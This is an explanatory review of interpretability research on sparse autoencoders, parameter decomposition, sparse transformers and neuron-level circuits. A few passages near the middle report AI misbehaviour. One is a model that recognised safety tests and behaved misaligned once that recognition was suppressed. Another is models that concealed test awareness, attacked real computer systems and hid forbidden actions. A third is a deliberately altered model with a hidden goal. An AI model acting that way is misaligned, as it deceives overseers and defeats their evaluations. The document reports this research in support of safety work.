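In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from the same model, changing only the random seed, and paired the latents whose directions matched best. For dictionaries with 131,072 latents on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents appeared under both seeds. The learned latents also depended on the seed in other models and on other data. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity.

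This finding means that no single dictionary can be read as a complete list of the model's features. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a useful decomposition rather than a complete list. The finding has at least two possible explanations. There may be no true list, only many equally good ways to divide up the activations, or there may be a true list much longer than 131,072 entries, of which each training run recovers a different part.

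### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the second picture in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from one fixed list of M, with non-negative strengths. They also assume that no set of up to 2K directions is close to linearly dependent. Specifically, for some constant γ > 0, combining the directions in such a set with coefficients v must give a vector of length at least γ|v|. This makes the sparse description of each activation vector unique, because if two different descriptions gave the same vector, their difference would be a combination of at most 2K directions with nonzero coefficients but zero length.

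Their first theorem extends this to the dictionary itself. Among dictionaries that meet the same condition, none can describe every vector exactly with fewer than K active directions, and a shorter dictionary would need at least 2K for some vectors. This justifies calling the features atomic, but the theorem requires every combination of K features to occur in the data. Even 1,000 features with K = 10 give about 10²³ combinations, far more than any real dataset contains.

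The second theorem matters more in practice, because it covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately right. If pᵢ is how often feature i is active and T(m) is the total frequency of all features beyond the m most common, a dictionary of size m recovers feature i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

for some constant C. This holds if no feature is almost always accompanied by another and if the allowed number of active latents matches K. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the recovered set expands from the most common features downwards. The guarantee is modest. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number grows only as √m, so a dictionary four times as large is sure to recover just twice as many. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share.

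A third theorem allows for hierarchies, in which, for example, "dog" is never active without "pet". It leads to an unexpected prediction about how latents split. If a dictionary has only one latent for pets, dogs and cats, it will learn roughly the "pet" direction. With two, it does best by learning "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single latent fires for pets in general. With three, "pet" can reappear as a separate latent if enough latents are allowed to be active at once.

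### Testing the theory from 512 to 131,072 latents

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK autoencoders on the vectors of 90 million texts, repeatedly doubling the dictionary size from 512 to 131,072 latents. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, the threshold Paulo and Belrose had used. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for the Google model and 69.4% for the NVIDIA model had a match in every larger dictionary.

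They also trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on separate datasets. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across datasets. At most 15% of principal components matched, with a median of 1%, so similarity between the datasets can't easily explain the overlap in directions.

The splitting prediction also held. The table shows how often the Google model's main latent for words starting with "a" fired on words with each of four different openings.

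| Latents in dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed part of the "a" direction. With 131,072, the general "a" latent returned alongside the specific ones. But the larger dictionaries also had more active latents, with k rising from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the small dictionaries the same k as the largest, the dip disappeared. Splitting in this case came mainly from allowing too few active latents, which fits the calculation above. Peng and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet had the same fault.

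These results are hard to reconcile with the view that dictionaries divide the activations at random, because two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions would almost never reach a similarity of 0.7. The results are still consistent with the seed experiments, because most latents in a large dictionary could vary from run to run. The roughly 3,000 persistent directions in a dictionary of 4,096 would make up only about 2% of a dictionary of 131,072, and according to the theory, they should be the most common features.

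It is also unclear whether the results apply inside a language model. Peng and colleagues tested finished text embeddings, and name residual streams as the natural next step. A residual stream also contains intermediate results that the network uses for only a layer or two, and these may not form a neat list of atoms.

### Autoencoders on random networks

Recurring latents might also reflect the statistics of text more than anything a network has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap, Tim Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model then described each latent from the texts that activated it, and used the description to predict which other texts would. The predictions were similarly accurate for trained and random networks, and several measures of reconstruction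 were also similar.

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still carry information about which token it received. An autoencoder can therefore find a latent that fires on one word, and such a latent is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues did find that latents from trained networks were more abstract, in that they tended to respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers, but the ratings did not reflect this difference.

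The experiment shows that the score can't prove an autoencoder has found learned structure. It doesn't show that a trained network's latents are meaningless, because a good method should also find whatever simple structure a random network inherits from its input. Researchers therefore need a measure that distinguishes trained networks from random ones. The sparsity of the Jacobians between latents did this in Farnik and colleagues' experiments, and tests that change a latent and observe the output can do it too.

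### Competition from simpler methods

If latents match the concepts a model uses, they should make some task easier. Probing is a standard candidate for that task. Researchers train a simple classifier to detect a concept from the activations. An ordinary linear probe uses the whole activation vector and needs labelled examples. A sparse probe uses only a few latents, so it might be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

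Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in early 2025 on Gemma 2 9B. The probes had to recognise users with harmful intentions, including when the request came with a jailbreak (extra text meant to get round the model's refusals). The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 examples, then tested them on other datasets and unseen jailbreaks. The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on the new data. The best single latent did worse, and using five or more closed most of the gap. Sparse probes were near perfect on data like their training set but lost accuracy on the new data, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Further training of the autoencoders on real chat conversations helped, but not enough to close the gap.

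Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 classification datasets. They chose conditions in which latents seemed most likely to help, such as few examples, wrong labels or a change in the data after training. Latents beat ordinary methods on some datasets. But when the team added latents to a set of ordinary methods and picked the best method for each task, they found no consistent improvement. In a later account, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they wrote that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

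Autoencoders did no better at steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. The 2025 benchmark AxBench compared methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Asking for the behaviour in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and autoencoders were not competitive. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov replied that the choice of latent was part of the problem. A latent that fires on a concept in the input may have little influence on the output. Picking latents by their effect on the output made steering two to three times better, which brought it close to some supervised methods.

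In a discussion of DeepMind's probing results, Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect decomposition might not produce better sparse probes, so the probes' failure is weak evidence about the quality of the latents. "Harmful intent" as the benchmark defines it may be a mixture of many concepts in the model. Another reader noted that rebuilding an activation vector always loses some information, so a probe on the latents starts with less. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that the performance gap was still a bad sign, because either the concept wasn't basic to the model or the autoencoder had failed to learn it, and a tool for safety work has to handle harmful intent in both cases.

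Marks preferred tests that depend partly on a person's understanding of the latents. In one earlier experiment, a classifier that guessed people's occupations from their biographies had come to rely on gender. The researchers found the latents related to gender and removed them, without using labelled data that distinguished gender from occupation. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too, and Marks accepted this as a reason to be less confident in the method.

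The evidence strongly supports starting with a linear probe or a prompt for anyone who already knows which concept to look for and can collect examples of it. It is weaker evidence about whether the latents are the directions the network uses, because a probe can outperform the latents by finding any direction that correlates with the label, even one the network never uses.

Autoencoders have done better when researchers didn't know what to look for. In the DeepMind study, researchers used them to discover that harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for example in how often they ended with a bracket, and then corrected the difference. This also improved the data for the ordinary probes, so the comparison slightly favoured those probes. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws with simpler tools.

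### Curved features

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that some features are not single directions. In GPT-2 small, groups of latents for the days of the week, the months and the years lay on circles. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, changing a day's position on such a circle changed the model's answers to questions like "What day comes two days after Monday?"

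A circle suits this kind of arithmetic because, if day n sits at (cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7)), adding two days is a rotation by about 103 degrees, whatever the starting day. A dictionary would probably use seven latents, one per day. Their directions would still show that Monday is closer to Tuesday (cosine 0.62) than to Thursday, but a list of the active latents would not show this, nor would an explanation that treated the seven as unrelated.

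Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) examines a larger case, how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve that winds through several dimensions. Individual latents each cover one stretch of the curve. Attention heads rotate the whole curve to compare the count with the line width, which is easier to describe geometrically than latent by latent.

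Peng and colleagues reply that curves are compatible with atomic features. If the strengths of a few fixed directions rise and fall together, the resulting vectors trace a curve even when the directions are unrelated. In their embedding models, small sets of latents reproduced the curves formed by dates and by colour codes. A narrower form of the objection still stands, because the seven-latent description may be accurate and still not show the rotation that the network performs.

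### Two laboratories change their priorities

Smith and colleagues had already announced in 2025 that the DeepMind team would do less fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. Besides their own probing results, they cited other groups' failure to show benefits for steering models or removing knowledge from them. They also noted that the clear successes were mostly in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions.

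In December of that year, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a wider change. The team had given up full reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main aim and now favoured problems whose solution would help make advanced AI safe. They cited their work on sparse autoencoders as an example of what had gone wrong. For much of 2024 they had measured progress by how well an autoencoder reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, without knowing how low the error had to be or what reducing it would make possible. They learned more from a few practical tasks.

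One such task came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's standard tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. Nanda and colleagues point out that directions from sparse autoencoders did no better on this task than ordinary steering directions. They still call autoencoders "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", noting that these helped uncover a hidden goal in a deliberately altered model. They recommend building a dataset when researchers can already state their question clearly.

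Some readers objected that nobody can predict the practical value of a fundamental discovery, and that research judged by short-term tasks will miss the most important discoveries. Nanda and colleagues accept that some of the field should keep doing fundamental research, but disagree among themselves about how much. They think researchers' tastes already favour it too heavily.

Anthropic kept working on autoencoders for longer, and its *Circuits Updates* for June (2026) includes preliminary work on a version that averages over a whole turn of conversation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier, replaces the sparse list with text. One copy of the language model turns an activation vector into a written description, a second copy turns the description back into a vector,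 and reinforcement learning trains both to make the reconstruction accurate. The method helped auditors find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested without saying so. It has no dictionary, so questions about splitting don't arise, but training doesn't directly reward a description for being true.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) announced that Anthropic's team had also moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. The team now favours research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new ways to describe a model's thinking at other levels of detail. Lindsey's first reason is the need to understand misbehaviour in current models. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions,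 and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less reliable, since Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing its reasoning down. These reasons concern urgency more than how well dictionaries work, whereas the DeepMind team changed course largely because its autoencoders had performed worse than simpler methods.

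## Sparsity in the weights: decomposing them, or training for it

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and most of the rotation methods start from activation vectors. But activations are the intermediate results of a computation, and the weights determine how the network gets from one result to the next. Some researchers therefore split the weights of a trained network into simple pieces and try to identify which pieces the network needs for each input. Others train new networks in which most weights are zero or most neurons are inactive, to make them easier to interpret.

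### Directions that are active but unused

A direction can be active on an input without affecting the output. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give an example from the attention layers of a small language model. An attention head selects which earlier tokens to read by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier one. One piece of the query matrix is strongly active on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs. Removing it affects the output mainly when the verb follows a word such as "it" or "there", because those words produce matching keys. After "she" or "they", the piece is still active, but removing it usually changes the output very little.

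Raw weights can also mislead in the opposite way, by suggesting a function that doesn't exist. The connection between two transcoder latents depends on a dot product, and when thousands of latents share a few hundred dimensions, most of these products are not zero. Two latents that are never active on the same text can therefore have a large weight between them. Researchers at Anthropic call such weights interference weights.

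### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed splitting the weights according to what each input needs. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), puts all of a network's weights into one long vector θ and writes it as a sum of components:

θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component has an entry for every weight in the network, so a single component can cover a computation that runs through several layers.

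Training penalises any difference between the sum of the components and the original weights. So that each input needs only a few components, APD also uses gradients to estimate how much each one affects the output on that input. It then runs the network with only the most influential components and penalises any change in the output. Another penalty encourages simpler components by adding up the singular values of their matrices, each raised to a power p below 1. With p = ½, the penalty is 1 for a matrix with singular values 1 and 0, and 1.41 for one with 0.5 and 0.5. This favours rank-one matrices, which respond to a single input direction and write to a single output direction.

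For example, a toy network might store three features as the columns of a matrix, 120 degrees apart in a plane. An input with only the second feature uses only the second column. The natural components are three matrices that each keep one column and set the others to zero. SVD can't find them, because it splits a rank-two matrix into only two parts.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on two toy models of this kind, one with five features in two dimensions and one with 40 features in ten. The components pointed in almost the same directions as the true columns, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996, but were about 11% and 7% too short. Training was brittle in the smaller model, which the researchers attributed to the large interference between its features.

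The next network computed x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs using only 50 MLP neurons. APD started with 130 components and found one for each of the 100 functions, even though the functions shared neurons. When the researchers removed half of the components at random but kept those an input needed, the output usually changed little. Removing the needed components damaged it much more. Some components also contributed to a second function, more often when the researchers split the 50 neurons between two layers.

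All these networks had known solutions, which makes the results easy to check but gives little evidence about language models. APD is also hard to scale, because every component is as large as the whole network. A thousand components for a model with 67 million parameters would require storing 67 billion numbers.

### Removing components in any combination

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, kept the same aims but made the components much smaller. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

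W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads the direction v and writes the direction u. Unlike in SVD, the directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, specifying a piece takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. A computation that spans several matrices corresponds to a group of pieces.

SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with a small trained network. For each piece and each token, this network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1, so less important pieces can be weakened more. Training pushes the importances down while keeping the model's output nearly the same under these random changes.

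Removing random subsets of the unimportant parts is a much stricter test than removing them all at once. Suppose a network uses a single weight of 1 for both cats and dogs. A false decomposition could split it into 1 for cats, 1 for dogs and a leftover of −1. These parts add up to the original weight, and the cat part alone gives the right answer on a picture of a cat. But if the leftover is removed and the dog part stays, the total becomes 2. Random removals expose this error, so training doesn't favor separate parts for cats and dogs.

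Random sampling can still miss rare combinations that do a lot of damage, so adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD; Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey) also uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging combination. It adds a penalty on how often each piece is important, which discourages merging unrelated computations into one piece.

### VPD on a language model

Earlier work had applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 small. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey applied VPD to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, but the decomposition used only 9,972. On average, 205 pieces were important for each token.

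The table shows how well the model predicted text with different pieces in place. The last column gives the share of its original training run that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
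| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 recovered about 10% when it replaced the activations at a single layer. VPD's figures cover a whole model, which is encouraging, but the comparison is rough because the two models differ so much in size.

How VPD compares with transcoders depends on the training objective. With the usual objectives, VPD lost less performance for a given number of active parts. But VPD optimises the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally optimise each layer's activations separately. When the researchers matched the objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although its results depended less on which objective they used for evaluation. They also tested coherence by asking a language model to find the one text that didn't use a piece among several that did. VPD's pieces were about as coherent as ordinary transcoder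 latents once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

VPD's clearest advantage was that its pieces didn't split. When the researchers varied the allowed number of pieces from half to four times the main setting, the number in use hardly changed. Transcoders kept using more latents as their dictionaries grew, mostly by splitting existing ones.

The method can also describe attention that several heads share. In the model's second layer, many heads attend to recent tokens. One query piece and one key piece, both important on over 96% of tokens, account for much of this attention across several heads. Removing the interaction between the two pieces eliminated most of the attention to recent tokens. Analyzing one head at a time would have split this mechanism into several.

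### How many pieces explain a prediction?

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey searched for the pieces of the model behind this prediction. They found six that were enough to raise the probability to 0.895 and that seem to explain the prediction completely. Four carry information about the princess to the next token, and the other two respond to the verb.

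But when the researchers chose the most damaging strengths for the pieces outside this set, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that allowed for such changes kept 150 pieces, and the probability then fell only to 0.443. The six pieces promote "her", but they don't suppress the other predictions the rest of the model would make. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey think the same problem affects much earlier work that finds circuits by learning which parts to keep.

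Their own decomposition also fails under a longer search for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces. They measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Complete robustness might be the wrong goal, because an adversary can combine many individually harmless bits of interference until they matter. Nobody has yet worked out how much robustness is enough.

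Editing the model gave similarly mixed results. The researchers changed the output direction of a piece that was active at the start of emoticons, so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. This worked, but a conventional update trained on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. The researchers had also picked emoticons because the relevant pieces looked unusually clean.

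The announcement *[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The lack of splitting supports this claim, but the weak robustness makes it seem optimistic.

### Sparse factors without a learned selector

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, use a simpler method that approximates a weight matrix as a product AB, where both A and B are mostly zeros. Each unit between the two matrices reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates. The method needs no second network to decide which units matter on each input.

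The number of nonzero entries is fixed, so the approximation can't be accurate everywhere. The method minimises the average of |hW − hAB|² over real activation (row) vectors h, which concentrates the accuracy on directions that occur in practice. It alternates between adjusting A and B, keeping only a set number of entries in each.

When replacing a single MLP matrix, the method matched the accuracy of transcoders and a modified VPD with less than 1% of their data. The original VPD objective didn't reach the accuracy needed for the comparison. Yan and colleagues searched for small circuits for tasks such as choosing the right pronoun. On GPT-2 and Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, their circuits generally had fewer connections at equal accuracy. They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small at once, but had to fine-tune the nonzero entries to stop errors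 from accumulating.

Having few connections doesn't guarantee that those connections are interpretable. Rotating the residual stream would make most of the zeros nonzero without changing the model's outputs, so the sparse factors depend partly on axes that could have been different in another training run. VPD's rank-one pieces avoid this problem because they remain rank-one after a rotation.

### Bilinear MLPs

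Weights would be easier to read if the layer's nonlinearity were simpler. In a bilinear MLP, each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, as in most recent language models, but applies no nonlinearity to either. Neuron k therefore computes (aₖ · x)(bₖ · x). Any direction in the layer's output is then a weighted sum of such products, which equals

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

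Q is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights, and the v's and λ's are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. If we ignore any bias terms, this formula is exact for every input.

For a single neuron that computes x₁x₂, Q has 0 on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues ½ and −½, which gives

x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4

The output is large and positive when the inputs have the same sign, and large and negative when they have opposite signs. Someone could read this from the weights without running the network.

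Michael Pearce, Thomas Dooms and colleagues developed this analysis in 2024. In MNIST classifiers, they found that a few eigenvectors for each digit accounted for most of the classification. Displayed as images, the main eigenvectors resembled strokes that count for or against the digit. These patterns were clear when the classifiers were trained on images with added noise, but without the noise the eigenvectors picked up stray pixels, so overfitting was visible in the weights. The researchers also used the eigenvectors to design patterns that fooled the classifiers.

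The output directions of a language model's hidden layer don't come with known meanings, as a digit classifier's ten outputs do, so the researchers used sparse autoencoders to choose which directions to analyse in small language models. A few eigenvectors still approximated many of these directions well, and one circuit combined negation with sentiment, as in "not good". The simple structure therefore partly carried over, but the analysis now depended on the autoencoders' dictionaries, which might split or merge features.

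The eigenvectors must also be perpendicular, so they can mix features whose directions are not perpendicular. The formula applies only to models trained or fine-tuned with bilinear MLPs.

### Softmax linear units

In 2022, before sparse autoencoders became popular, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to prevent polysemantic neurons by changing the activation function. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight:

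SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax weights across the layer add up to 1, so large inputs suppress small ones. Inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while inputs of (1, 1, 1, 1) become 0.25 each. A feature concentrated in one neuron therefore passes through much more strongly than one spread over four.

The share of neurons with an apparent meaning rose from 35% to 60%. SoLU alone made the models worse, however, so Elhage and colleagues added layer normalisation after it. This restored performance but weakened the pressure against spreading features over many neurons. For example, SoLU turns (1, 0, 1, 0) into (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0) and (4, 0, 4, 0) into (1.96, 0, 1.96, 0), but normalisation then turns both into (1, −1, 1, −1). A model could therefore spread features over many neurons as small activations, which the normalisation would amplify again. The researchers found signs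 that this happened, which suggested that SoLU had partly hidden superposition instead of removing it.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-2-style transformers with sparse connections on Python code. After each optimiser step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened the limit gradually over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Zeroed weights still receive gradients, so a weight can return if an update makes it large enough. The researchers also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point where a component reads or writes.

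Sparse weights give the residual stream a privileged basis, because training favours axes along which features need few connections. Gao and colleagues found that the kurtosis of the stream's activations rose as the weights became sparser.

To measure circuit size, they wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned which neurons, attention channels and stream coordinates the model needed, and fixed the rest at their average activations. They counted the nonzero weights between the remaining parts. At the same overall prediction loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than a dense model's.

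This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The search removes whole neurons and channels, not single connections, so every weight between two remaining parts of a dense model counts, even if it has almost no effect. But the small circuits also led to testable explanations.

Twelve parts and nine connections were enough for the quotation-mark task. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The main components had only 41 connections to the whole network, including the nine in the circuit.

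Another circuit decides how many brackets should close a list. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than circuit size alone, because the researchers used the explanation to predict an error on new inputs.

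With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. But the researchers couldn't get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they don't expect such models to match the most capable ones, partly because they take more compute to train. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes having to train a new model as a downside that the researchers accept because this training guarantees sparse interactions without interference weights.

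### Linking sparse models to dense ones

A sparse model would be more useful if it explained an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues therefore trained some sparse models together with "bridges", which translate activation vectors between the two models before every attention and MLP stage. The training loss penalises translation errors in both directions. It also penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that begin in one model and finish in the other.

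The researchers then changed one interpretable coordinate in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. Switching the coordinate for the type of quotation mark sharply raised the dense model's probability of the other mark. In a second test, changing a coordinate related to lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, and the researchers chose the coordinates by hand. The tests show that some directions in the two models correspond, but the dense model could still compute its answer differently from the sparse one.

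The circuits may be incomplete even within the sparse models. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the models' real computations. This is plausible given the VPD result, where six pieces reproduced a prediction but left out most of what the model needed. Gao and colleagues showed that removing their circuits severely damages performance, which makes the circuits necessary but doesn't rule out other important parts. They acknowledge that fixing activations at their average is an imperfect test.

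### Can anyone describe a single weight?

Circuits explain weights on one narrow task at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has a consistent role across all the text a model sees. They removed one MLP weight, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those tokens. Removing one weight, for example, mostly affected predictions around verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted".

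To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance and apply to no more than half of the text, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose rule passed on the text used to write it, on one new sample, and reliably across ten new samples.

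| Model | Original text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Matching dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the most reliable, since most of the dense models' apparent successes disappear there. The matched pair in the middle rows is the fairest comparison, and it clearly favours the sparse model. Part of the gap arises because a dense model spreads its computation over many weights whose tiny effects are hard to measure individually. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable short description.

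### A transformer with known active neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Using TinyStories, they trained a five-layer model with 256 residual stream coordinates and 8,192 neurons in each MLP. For every token, each MLP keeps only its eight largest activations, whereas SoLU only weakens small ones.

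They had a language model describe 100 neurons and use the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for neurons in a dense model of the same width. Guessing would give 50%. The limit on active neurons explains more of the improvement than the extra width does. Circuits were also small, with 49 neurons or fewer reproducing at least 95% of the probability of the expected word in 15 of 16 prompts, and a median of 12.

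The model can also be used to test dictionary methods, because each MLP's output is a sum of at most eight known directions, one per active neuron. This is the structure that a sparse autoencoder assumes. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. They matched each true direction to the closest learned one and averaged the cosine similarities.

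The transcoder scored 0.709 and the autoencoder 0.465, while 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. The transcoder also had about a quarter of the autoencoder's reconstruction error. It beat the autoencoder in every variant the researchers tried, including ones with the wrong number of active latents, so its success doesn't depend on copying the MLP's exact form.

The likely reason is that the transcoder receives the MLP's input and has to learn when each neuron becomes active, while the autoencoder receives only the output, which many different sets of directions can reconstruct fairly well. The result is strong evidence for using transcoders rather than autoencoders to recover an MLP's own units. But even under ideal conditions, the transcoder's directions were often far from the true ones although its reconstruction error was only about 1%, so low error is a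 poor guide to whether a dictionary is correct.

Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to study how polysemantic neurons form. They trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the model's middle layer, which has 8,192. About 150 original neurons, often with unrelated meanings, accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron combined body parts, time expressions and what follows "they". Each original neuron relied mainly on about 20 dense ones. A dense neuron's weights resembled a weighted average of those of the original neurons it combined, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled matches.

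This demonstrates superposition more realistically than the original toy models did, because the features came from training on text. But the researchers forced the dense layer to copy a layer eight times as wide. A dense layer trained directly on language may learn a different set of features that fits its own neurons better.

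## The network's own neurons as the basis

The MLP neurons of a language model form a basis that requires no extra training. Explanations in terms of neurons have no reconstruction error, and the number of neurons is fixed, so researchers don't have to choose a dictionary size. Most researchers gave up on neurons because so many neurons looked polysemantic, but the evidence was always mixed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for over 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers represented many features with overlapping combinations of neurons, while middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for broader features of the context.

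### Measuring inside the MLP

Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and at Stanford, compared neurons with sparse autoencoders on a simple grammatical task. After "The parents", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. They used four sentence patterns of increasing difficulty, with 300 sentence pairs for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it.

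Their score m is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs. To test a circuit C, they kept its components and fixed all others at their average activations. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component fixed. If the whole model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the fixed model by 0 and the circuit by 3.6, faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula but fixes the circuit and keeps everything else. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

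In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from activations inside the MLPs were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLPs' outputs. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had used the outputs as the "neuron" baseline, which made neurons look much worse than they were.

The number of components needed to explain a behaviour depends on where they are measured, because each neuron writes along a fixed vector that usually spreads over all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream. Suppose one neuron is responsible for a behaviour and its effect passes equally through every coordinate. A circuit of neurons then needs only that neuron, but a circuit of 200 output coordinates would account for only about 5% of the behaviour. The nonlinearity singles out the neurons' axes, and a matrix then mixes them to produce the output.

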